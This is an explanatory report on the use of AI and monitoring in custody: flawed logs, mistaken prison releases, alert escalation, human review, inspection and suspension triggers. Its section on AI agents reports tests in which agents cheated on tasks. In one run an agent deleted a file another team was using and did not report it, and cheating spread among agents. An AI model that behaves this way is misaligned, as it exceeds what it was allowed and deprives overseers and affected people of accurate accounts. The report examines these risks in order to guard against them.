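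Other scores depend more heavily on staff opinion. The ministry's separate OASys Violence Predictor draws partly on a questionnaire that prison staff complete, with sections such as "temper control" and "attitudes", according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. The Prison Reform Trust says that staff sometimes copy inaccurate passages from one assessment to the next, which makes the original error hard to trace. Repeated copying can also make one officer's old guess look as if several officers had independently confirmed it.

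### When a log shows a check that nobody made

Some custodial records are wrong about whether staff did their jobs. Rajwinder Singh died at HMP Wandsworth in London in 2023. The journalist David Shipley attended part of the inquest in July 2025 and heard evidence that the logs of staff contact with Singh did not match the cell visits shown on CCTV. In *Can AI prevent prison violence?*, Shipley calls the case extreme but argues that prison records are often of very low quality, and that AI working from bad data would be "worse than useless".

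The case matters for any future model that uses logs of cell checks, such as one that predicts medical emergencies or advises managers how often staff should check on someone. It is not direct evidence against the violence estimator, which learns from assault records and does not use those logs.

Suppose a prison service trains such a model on 10,000 nights of records. Staff made all their checks on 6,000 nights and missed some on the other 4,000. They recorded the missed checks on 1,000 of those nights, but on the other 3,000 they filled in the log as if they had made every check. These figures are invented.

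| Nights | Number | Emergencies causing serious harm | Rate per 10,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff made every check | 6,000 | 6 | 10 |
| Staff missed checks | 4,000 | 16 | 40 |
| Log shows every check | 9,000 | 18 | 20 |
| Log shows missed checks | 1,000 | 4 | 40 |

In reality, making every check cuts the rate of serious harm by three quarters, from 40 to 10. The model learns only from the log, in which the rate falls by half, from 40 to 20. The log wrongly records checks as made on 3,000 nights, so the model counts the 12 people who came to harm on those nights as people whom checks failed to protect. A manager who asks it whether the prison can safely check less often will get an answer that is too reassuring.

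If staff never admitted missing a check, the records would show every check as done, and the model could not learn whether checks work. Collecting more records wouldn't help, because they would contain the same kind of false entries. The standard way to catch mistakes is to test the model on records it had not seen before, but the model would appear accurate because those records come from the same logs.

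A program that rated wings on how reliably they made their checks would do even worse. A wing whose officers honestly left gaps for missed checks would score below one whose officers filled in every box without leaving the office, and the second wing might then get fewer inspections.

Records of how people died have similar weaknesses. ICPA's review of deaths in custody says that American prisons and jails often report them inaccurately, and cites an analysis in which 40% of deaths between October 2019 and September 2023 were listed as undetermined. One such death was that of LaShawn Thompson, whom staff found unresponsive in Atlanta's Fulton County Jail in 2022. The medical examiner could not determine the cause, but a second, independent review found severe neglect. A model trained on the first finding would have had no basis for linking his death to how the jail had treated him.

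### The mistaken releases of 2025

Poor records can also let people out too soon. Prisons in England and Wales released 262 people by mistake in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMP Wandsworth to trial AI to stop early release errors*. Part of the rise came from a scheme to relieve overcrowding by letting some prisoners leave after 40% of their sentences. *Victims’ Commissioner responds to mistaken early prison releases under the SDS40 scheme* reports that 37 people who had breached restraining orders were released because staff had logged their offences incorrectly. The scheme excluded such people, so the error was in the records, whereas in Arizona it was in the rule.

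In the best-known case, HMP Chelmsford released Hadush Kebatu by mistake on 24 October 2025. He was serving 12 months for sexual offences against a 14-year-old girl and a woman, and a contractor was due to take him to an immigration removal centre that day for deportation. Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, investigated for the government. Her *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (2026) found that the discharge list correctly gave his destination, but as "DEIRC", which reception staff probably did not understand. His file also carried a high-profile alert, but it triggered no extra checks.

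Owens examined 35 cases in detail and judged that 80% of them created a real risk to the public. In one, staff overlooked an earlier sentence and gave a man too much credit for time on remand. He was free for 174 days and committed a firearms offence. In another, staff at HMP Humber found an unread warrant for a further 45 days only because a different mistaken release had prompted them to search the mailbox. At HMP Hull, the inbox for court documents received more than 60 emails in two hours. Court clerks, who have to enter the same results in several systems, told Owens they often felt "set up to fail".

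As part of its first response, the government sent an AI team into Wandsworth. Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, told the House of Lords that the team had suggested a staff chatbot and software to cross-check aliases, since some offenders have more than 20 (Parallel Parliament, *Accidental Prison Releases Debate*, 2025). The Ministry of Justice then committed £10 million to AI tools. By April 2026 it had begun installing software that extracts key details from court emails, and every prison that receives people from court had a "smart inbox" that sorts misdirected messages.

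These tools address some of the causes Owens identified better than others.

| Cause | Main response | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff miscalculate a sentence | The Calculate Release Dates Service | It needs complete and correct information |
| Staff miss a document | Software that reads and sorts court emails | It cannot find a document the court never sent |
| The court records the wrong result | More clerks and manual checks | Clerks still work under heavy time pressure |
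| Staff confuse two people | Alias matching, and fingerprint trials since August 2026 | A false match could attach one man's sentence to another |

Mistaken releases fell 32% to 179 in the year to March 2026, but AI can explain little of this drop because the ministry was still testing most of the tools in selected prisons for much of that year. The comparison also starts from an unusually bad year. The House of Commons Library's *Prisoners released in error* reports that the prison service blames part of the earlier rise on initial problems with the overcrowding scheme. The latest figure may also grow, because some mistakes are discovered only when the person returns to custody.

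The clearest published result comes from a simpler measure than the AI tools, the hourly checks that the ministry introduced in the Crown Court in March 2026 to flag every case in which someone's custody status had changed. The ministry says these checks prevented ten mistaken releases in their first month, but it has not published a similar count for the AI tools. Experienced staff might help as much as the checks or the AI tools. The Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) lists the loss of sentence-calculation specialists among the warning signs that had been visible for years.

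All this effort aims to prevent people from being released too early. Owens points out that the same miscalculations can also cause people to be held unlawfully past their release dates, and she recommended that ministers set a tolerable level for both kinds of error. A new tool could reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. If the alias software wrongly links a man due for release on Friday to a stranger's warrant, he may spend the weekend in his cell while staff correct the mistake, and the official count of mistaken releases will not include the delay.

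England also faced Arizona's problem in 2026, when a new Sentencing Act changed the rules on release. The UK government says that by September it had updated more than 20 prison and probation systems to apply the new law. It was right to start before the old rules expired. To check whether the updates worked, the ministry could ask specialists to recalculate a random sample of release dates by hand, then publish how many of the systems' dates were too early and how many were too late.

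### Whether sensors could expose false records

Supporters of monitoring can argue that prisons should install more sensors because their written records are so poor. An officer can log a visit he did not make, but he cannot easily fake camera footage of it.

Individual cases show that recordings can expose inaccurate logs. CCTV revealed discrepancies in the logs about Rajwinder Singh, and Oxevision images helped expose entries that staff had falsified about Elise Sebastian. But both discoveries came after a death. The cameras were running when staff made the inaccurate entries and evidently did not prevent them, so someone has to compare the recording with the log while the person is still alive.

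This need not take long. If a manager checks a random sample of log entries against the footage, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of entries that are false)^(number checked)

If one entry in ten is false, checking 20 entries gives an 88% chance of finding at least one false one. A prison could do this every week with its existing corridor cameras, without filming anyone in a cell. Software could also compare every entry with movement at the cell door and list those that do not match, although a person would still have to find out why.

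Some prison CCTV footage is not good enough for investigating mistakes. Owens found that the CCTV at Chelmsford had no sound, which made it much less useful for working out how staff came to release Kebatu, and that the quality of equipment varied between prisons. She recommended adding audio across the prison estate. This would help investigators but also record prisoners' conversations, so prisons would need a stronger reason to install microphones on the wings than at the gate.

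A sensor at the door also measures only part of a check. It can confirm that an officer stopped outside a cell at 2 am, but he may have glanced at a shape under a blanket and walked on. If managers judge him only by the sensor, he has an incentive to do this when he is behind on his round. A model trained on the sensor's data would avoid the false entries in the log, but it would count his two-second pause as a completed check.

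## How an alert or decision should reach a person who can act

Escalation means passing an alert or decision to a person with the authority, information and time to act on it. On the Essex wards, staff received alerts but did not always go to the patient. At ICE, officers received recommendations to detain people and almost never rejected one. A custodian that installs AI therefore has to plan what staff will do with its output.

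Published guidance covers part of that plan. *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022) recommends that every hospital have a written procedure that covers outages and temporary staff. It was written for a forum of English nursing directors, with a working group that included a managing director from Oxevision's supplier. Neither the paper nor NHS England sets a time limit for answering an alert. Industrial guidance and research on hospital alarms fill some of the gaps. The time limits below are inferences from past failures, and a custodian would need to test them on its own wards or wings.

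### From detection to record

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance for industrial plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alert that requires no action should not be raised. If a tile turns amber because a patient is lingering by his door, staff need to know who should go and what to do there.

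Suppose a locked ward with 20 bedrooms has a shift leader and two support workers at night. The support workers are the first and second responders, and help must begin within five minutes of an emergency starting.

| Step | Named person | Time limit | If the limit passes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Shift leader, who tests the system at handover | 60 seconds | The next in-person check is the backup | Industrial guidance; limit inferred |
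| Alert | First responder, who carries a tablet | 5 seconds | The office monitor and the second responder's tablet sound | Inference |
| Acknowledgement | First responder | 20 seconds | Second responder, then after 20 more seconds everyone on this ward and the next | Alarm research; limit inferred |
| Arrival | Whoever acknowledged | 90 seconds | Second responder and the next ward | Inference |
| In-person check | Whoever arrived | 30 seconds | Shift leader calls the emergency team | Ward guidance; limit inferred |
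| Record | Whoever arrived; shift leader signs | End of shift | Ward manager | Ward guidance; limit inferred |

If the first responder misses the alert and the second answers it, these limits add up to three minutes and 45 seconds. That leaves 75 seconds to start treatment.

Acknowledging an alert is the riskiest step because it stops the alert from going to anyone else. If the first responder acknowledges it but does not arrive, the second responder sets off 90 seconds late and may finish checking the patient only five seconds before the deadline. So for the most serious alerts, both should set off immediately, unless one is with a patient who cannot be left.

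The bathroom alert in Essex sounds after a patient has been inside for three minutes. If an emergency began as soon as she went in, staff who met every later time limit would still not finish their check until five minutes and 25 seconds had passed. A shorter timer would go off during ordinary showers even more often. If a patient is at such high risk that three minutes alone is too long, someone needs to stay with her.

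Part of the case for naming one responder comes from nurses. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, nurses said that staffing and the division of labour affected how quickly they responded, and that they wanted clear responsibility for alarms. They also paid more attention to alarms for patients they knew to be seriously ill. This makes sense in a hospital, but in custody it could delay help for someone whom staff have wrongly judged to be well, as nurses did with Jason Phillips. The time limits should therefore be the same for everyone.

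Odunlade and colleagues say that staff who suspect self-harm should not delay an emergency response by checking the screen first. A responder could glance at the video while walking, but should not be able to close the alert until she reaches the room. In a prison, she must also be able to open the door. If the rules forbid officers to enter a cell alone at night, the 90 seconds must include the wait for a second officer.

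On arrival, the responder checks that the person is breathing normally and, if there is any doubt, tries to rouse them. The second responder brings the emergency equipment without waiting to be asked. Afterwards, the responder records what she found and whether the alert was false. The system should add the times automatically.

The record should also show where the staff member was. Elspeth Devanney told the Lampard Inquiry (2026) that staff can open Oxevision's clear view from the office monitor as well as from a tablet, so a record that someone opened it does not prove that anyone went to the room. If staff used the tablet to scan a tag beside each door, the record would show that someone had been there, though not how carefully they checked.

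### Muting, broken sensors and power cuts

Staff need to be able to silence an alarm, if only to let other patients sleep. They could mute it for the 90 seconds they have to reach the room, after which it would sound again. The system should have a minimum volume that nobody on the ward can lower. Each staff member should have a personal login so that investigators can find out who muted an alert, which they could not do after Morgan-Rose Hart's death.

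When a sensor stops working, the screen can look the same as it does when the patient is fine. Each device should therefore send a signal every minute. If two signals in a row fail to arrive, the patient's tile on the screen should change to "not monitored" and the shift leader should get an alert. Staff should then check that room as often as they would if it had no sensor.

The same display would help patients who refuse the camera. Odunlade and colleagues worry that staff may overlook rooms where the system is off, particularly after a shift change or when a new patient moves in. They advise against fitting the system in only some of a ward's bedrooms, but this is hard to reconcile with NHS England's insistence that its use be decided patient by patient. A clear list of unmonitored rooms at each handover would reduce the risk without making anyone accept a camera.

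Batteries can keep the cameras, wi-fi and tablets working through a short power cut. For a longer one, staff need a printed list of the rooms that shows how often to check each. Checking 20 rooms every 15 minutes takes about two thirds of one worker's time, so the plan must name an on-call manager who can send someone to take over her other work.

Many wards also have more temporary staff at night. Odunlade and colleagues recommend training at least 85% of a ward's staff before switching on the system. With 85% trained, a night shift of three people picked at random would have a 39% chance of including at least one untrained person, and agency workers make this more likely. NHS England wants training to include them. Odunlade and colleagues also say that nobody should use the system before being judged competent, which the shift leader can enforce by checking who is carrying the tablets.

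### The rescue chain

A monitor rescues someone only if every step works:

share rescued = share of emergencies detected × share of those alerts seen × share of those people reached in time

Suppose the software detects 95% of emergencies, staff see 90% of the resulting alerts, and they reach the person in time for 80% of the alerts they see. Out of 1,000 emergencies, the software misses 50, nobody sees the alert in 95, and staff arrive too late in 171. They reach the person in time in the remaining 684, or about 68%. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% detection even though almost a third of people do not get help in time.

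The table shows what happens if the custodian halves the failures at one step.

| Improvement | Detected | Seen | Reached in time | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% |
| Half as many misses | 97.5% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Half as many unseen alerts | 95% | 95% | 80% | 72% |
| Half as many late arrivals | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% |

Faster arrival helps most because arrival is the weakest step. Making the software more sensitive could reduce the share of people rescued. If detection rose to 99% but staff saw only 80% of the alerts, that share would fall to 63%.

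A second responder can greatly increase the share of people reached in time. Suppose staff are late only because the first responder is busy 20% of the time with something she cannot leave. If the second is also busy 20% of the time, independently of the first, both are busy only 4% of the time. The share reached in time rises to 96%, and the share rescued rises to 82%. Most of the gain disappears if the two are usually busy at the same time, for example because lifting a patient takes both of them.

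Industrial regulators also count the human response as part of an alarm. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the most basic class of safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. In the invented ward, the alarm reduces the number of people who get no timely help from 1,000 to 316, a factor of about three. To reach a factor of ten, the ward would have to get timely help to 90% of people, which requires a success rate of about 96.5% at each of the three steps.

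The calculation leaves out people staff would have found on ordinary rounds, so the ward as a whole may do better than 68%. It also assumes that everyone reached in time gets the right treatment. If only 90% do, the 68% falls to 62%.

### Testing the staff before switch-on

Before putting the system into use, the custodian should test whether staff arrive in time after an alert. Only the custodian can test this, because a supplier's demonstration in an empty room shows only that detection works. Once the monitor is running, managers may plan around it and nurses may rely on it before anyone knows whether the response works.

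A ward could run 20 unannounced drills at different hours, including 3 am with agency staff on duty. If staff arrive in time for 16, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Twenty drills are therefore enough to identify a badly understaffed ward but not to distinguish a good one from an average one. The ward should keep running drills and combine the results.

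In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) used a questionnaire and video to study how nurses responded to alarms in a neonatal unit with private rooms. A custodian could similarly compare what staff say they do when they receive an alert with corridor footage of drills.

Staff also have to cope with false alerts, which drills do not reproduce. The supplier could run the system for two weeks before the official start and count the alerts. An extra worker, on top of normal staffing, should answer every alert, since any of them might be real. If this takes her three hours a day, the ward needs to find those three hours or reduce the number of alerts before she leaves.

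Industrial limits on alarm rates are too high for staff who must answer each alert in person. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites the industry guide EEMUA 191, which recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. The two South Australian homes together had about one false alert every 44 minutes, well within this limit, and staff still fell behind. A control room operator can deal with many alarms without getting up, but a carer has to leave one resident and walk to another.

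Training helps but is unlikely to make up for too few staff. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses in intensive care responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. Ineffective responses included silencing an alarm without finding its cause. Many of those alarms may not have mattered, so the figures do not show how often nurses missed emergencies. But a custodian should not assume that a training day will get 90% of alerts answered.

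### What a reviewer needs

Decisions about liberty, discipline or treatment usually allow more time than an emergency does. The Council of Europe's draft commentary calls for human review, meaningful information about the AI's role, and an effective remedy before a competent authority. It does not specify how much time or independence a reviewer needs, and much of what follows is therefore inference.

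Suppose a program recommends moving a prisoner to higher security after two recorded fights. The reviewer must be able to leave him where he is without asking a supervisor's permission or harming her own career. She should not report to a manager who has a target for the number of moves. The program must also be able to recommend either result. After a 2017 change, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) used in U.S. immigration detention could no longer recommend release.

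The official making the decision needs the original incident reports as well as the program's score, and she needs to hear from the prisoner. A report may say he was fighting when he was pulling two other men apart. She should write down a provisional decision before she sees the program's recommendation. If she then changes her mind, she should record which fact persuaded her.

A reviewer who needs 15 minutes to read the file, 10 to hear the prisoner and 5 to write her reasons can finish 14 cases in a seven-hour day. A manager who gives her 40 cases a day leaves her ten and a half minutes for each, and should expect her to agree with the program in most of them.

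The prison should tell the prisoner in writing, in a language he can read, that a program was involved, which facts counted against him, how to correct any that are wrong, and what would lead to a different decision. If it must protect an informant's name, it can still tell him that it believes he took part in a fight on a particular wing in March, which may be enough for him to show that he was in hospital at the time.

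He also needs a way to appeal to someone outside the prison who can change the decision. The Council of Europe's commentary mentions courts and data protection authorities. Their powers differ, and a data protection authority may be able to order the prison to correct his file but not to move him back. The appeal also has to be quick, because winning after six months will not help him if he is due for release in five.

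Staff sometimes have to act before any of this is possible, for example to separate two men who are fighting. They should do so, but any restriction they impose should end after 24 hours unless a reviewer renews it. The commentary calls risk assessments "dynamic processes", which suggests that even a sound decision needs a review date.

Requests for treatment need a different default, because delay can do more harm than an unnecessary appointment. If software puts a detainee's request to see a doctor in the routine queue and he says he is getting worse, a nurse should see him promptly, without his having to win an appeal first.

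### What override rates can reveal

An override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but a normal-looking rate can also be misleading. Suppose a program recommends detention for 800 people and release for 200. Officers reject 120 of the recommendations to release and none of the recommendations to detain. The override rate is 12%, but the officers have not freed anyone the program recommended detaining. Custodians should publish separate override rates for recommendations to detain and recommendations to release.

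No particular override rate is correct. Officers should rarely need to override an accurate program, and a high rate may reflect an officer's prejudice. Officers could easily meet a target by rejecting recommendations in cases that hardly matter. An individual officer's rate is also unreliable when she handles few cases. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an officer who reviews 20 has a 12% chance of seeing no mistakes, so even an excellent reviewer could have an override rate of zero.

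Planting errors tests reviewers more directly. A manager could copy 30 closed files, add a serious mistake to each, such as someone else's conviction, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers catch 12 of the 30 mistakes, their detection rate is 40%. The copies must carry invented names, and someone must remove them before they affect a real person's record. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which files are tests.

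### What AI agents may do alone

A language-model agent is a program that uses text-based AI to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading a prisoner's complaint, searching his file and sending a reply. Prison officials with a long backlog could be tempted to let agents handle complaints or decide which requests for a doctor are urgent.

Agents differ greatly in how honestly they complete their work. As part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and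 did not report it.

The scenarios did not involve prisons, and the individual rates are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for a custodian to ignore which model its supplier uses, or to let the supplier change models without new tests.

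In custody, the equivalent cheating would be closing complaints without investigating them. If a prison received 5,000 complaints a year and the rates carried over exactly, the best model would improperly close 40 and the worst 3,140. Even those 40 could include a report of an assault by an officer. The risk would probably be greater if managers judged the agent by how many complaints it closed.

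A prison should have a person check an AI agent's results, because a check by a second AI agent is not enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which cheating spread when agents saw one another's work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, and 94% did when they saw a cheat that had been accepted. The prison should therefore also keep agents from seeing how others closed their cases.

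A sensible rule is that an agent may act alone if its action helps a case reach a person and staff can easily undo it. It could confirm that a complaint has arrived, forward it to the right office, remind someone of a deadline or mark a medical request as more urgent. It could also draft a reply for staff to check against the file. It should not close a complaint, make a request less urgent, dismiss an alert, change a record, punish anyone or order the use of force.

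The Council of Europe's commentary supports parts of this rule. It would limit healthcare chatbots to giving advice and leave professionals responsible for treatment. It would also absolutely forbid automating any device that remotely immobilises people on probation.

Staff would still need to check the requests that an agent did not mark as urgent. If one in 50 of these should have been marked urgent, a nurse who read 100 at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. Staff should also count how many requests the agent marks as urgent, because if it marks nearly all of them, the label will soon stop helping staff tell which ones are urgent.

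### Outside inspection

Custodians have reasons to overlook their own failures, so someone else needs to see the evidence. In the ICPA review of deaths in custody, Michele Deitch writes that a death officially classed as "natural" may reflect a failure to respond to a medical emergency. Another article in the review suggests asking whether investigators had full access to the dead person's security, grievance and medical files. Investigators should also ask for the alert log if the person was in a monitored room.

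Inspectors should be able to read these logs through their own accounts, without asking the custodian for a copy. The logs should show every alert, who acknowledged it, when someone arrived, what they found, and any outage or change of settings. For decision tools, the logs should also show the recommendation, the reviewer's provisional and final decisions, and the software version. Custodians should keep these records for five years, longer than the EU's six-month minimum.

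Odunlade and colleagues recommend an audit at least once a year, done jointly with the supplier. A joint audit may help fix technical faults, but the supplier has an interest in the result, so inspectors should also do their own audit. The nursing directors' guidance also limits the use of identifiable video to investigations of serious harm or death. That protects patients' privacy, and inspectors can study most near misses without video because the log would show, for example, that an alert went unanswered for 12 minutes.

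Incidents should be reported whether or not anyone was hurt. The system could automatically report every missed time limit to the ward manager and send inspectors a monthly total. Staff would report any incidents the software failed to detect. If a ward files no reports for several months, inspectors should visit it to find out why.

New Zealand's prison oversight body investigates deaths, inspects prisons, handles complaints and studies wider themes, according to ICPA. An inspector who sees all of this work could notice that prisoners on one wing had been complaining about unanswered alarms for months before a man died there. England and Wales have several bodies that examine deaths in custody, which gives each death more scrutiny but makes it harder to ensure that anyone carries out all their recommendations.

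### When to suspend a system

The Council of Europe's commentary says that prisons should stop using a system if they cannot prevent the harm it does, but it does not define when that point comes. Custodians should decide this before they switch the system on, because afterwards they will have money and reputations to protect. The triggers in this table are inferences.

| Trigger | What to suspend | What staff do meanwhile | Condition for restarting |
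|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts are not reaching responders | Reliance on the monitor | Return to the earlier schedule of checks | A test alert gets through |
| The monitor misses an emergency it was meant to detect | Reliance on that type of alert, on every ward with the same software | Check people at risk more often | Someone outside the ward finds and fixes the cause |
| Staff are late for more than a fifth of drills in a month | Any reduction in checks | Add staff or reduce false alerts | A new set of drills succeeds |
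| A program applies a wrong rule | All its recommendations | Decide from the files and reopen past cases | Specialists check a sample by hand |
| An AI agent closes a case or alters a record without permission | The agent's access | Reopen every case it handled | Inspectors agree |

When staff temporarily stop relying on a monitor and go back to making every check, they can leave it running if patients agree, since a faulty alarm may still detect something. But a faulty risk score should be hidden from staff at once, because it could influence them even if they know it is wrong.

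The shift leader should be able to suspend reliance on a monitor without waiting for a manager. Inspectors should be able to order a suspension too, although in many places this would require a change in the law. They would also need to confirm that there were enough staff to make the extra checks.

### The objection that this costs too much

A custodian could reasonably object that it cannot afford these measures. Keeping one extra responder on duty at all hours takes about 4.5 full-time workers, or 5.4 after allowing for leave and sickness. If each worker costs £35,000 a year, which is an invented but modest figure, the total for a single ward is about £190,000 a year. Reviewers who hear 14 cases a day instead of 40 also cost nearly three times as much per case.

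Some parts of the plan cost almost nothing, such as naming a responder, setting a minimum volume and printing a list of rooms. Reducing false alerts saves staff time. A custodian could also concentrate its reviewers on decisions that keep someone locked up or move him to harsher conditions, and use quicker checks for decisions that favour him and do not put others at risk.

The remaining cost of staff to answer alerts and review recommendations is part of the price of the system. If a hospital can afford the cameras but not the staff, the cameras will record emergencies that nobody responds to. A prison that cannot afford to review a program's recommendations properly has no good basis for claiming that its staff make the decisions.

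The objection is strongest for small care homes. If a home has two carers on duty at night and both are lifting a resident, it cannot get someone to another resident within 90 seconds, and it may not be able to afford a third carer. The home could still use a fall sensor, but staff should keep making their usual rounds and tell residents and their families that they may not be able to respond to an alert right away.
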